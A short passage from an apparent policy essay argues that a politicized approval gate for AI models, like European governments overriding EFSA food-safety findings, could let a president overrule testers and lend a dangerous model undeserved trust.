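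A politicized gate for AI could also approve a dangerous model. European governments that ignored EFSA's findings almost always did so to keep a crop out. With AI, a president who wanted to stay ahead of China, or who owed a developer a favour, might overrule testers who had found a real danger. Official approval could then be worse than having no gate, because customers would trust the model more than its test results justified.
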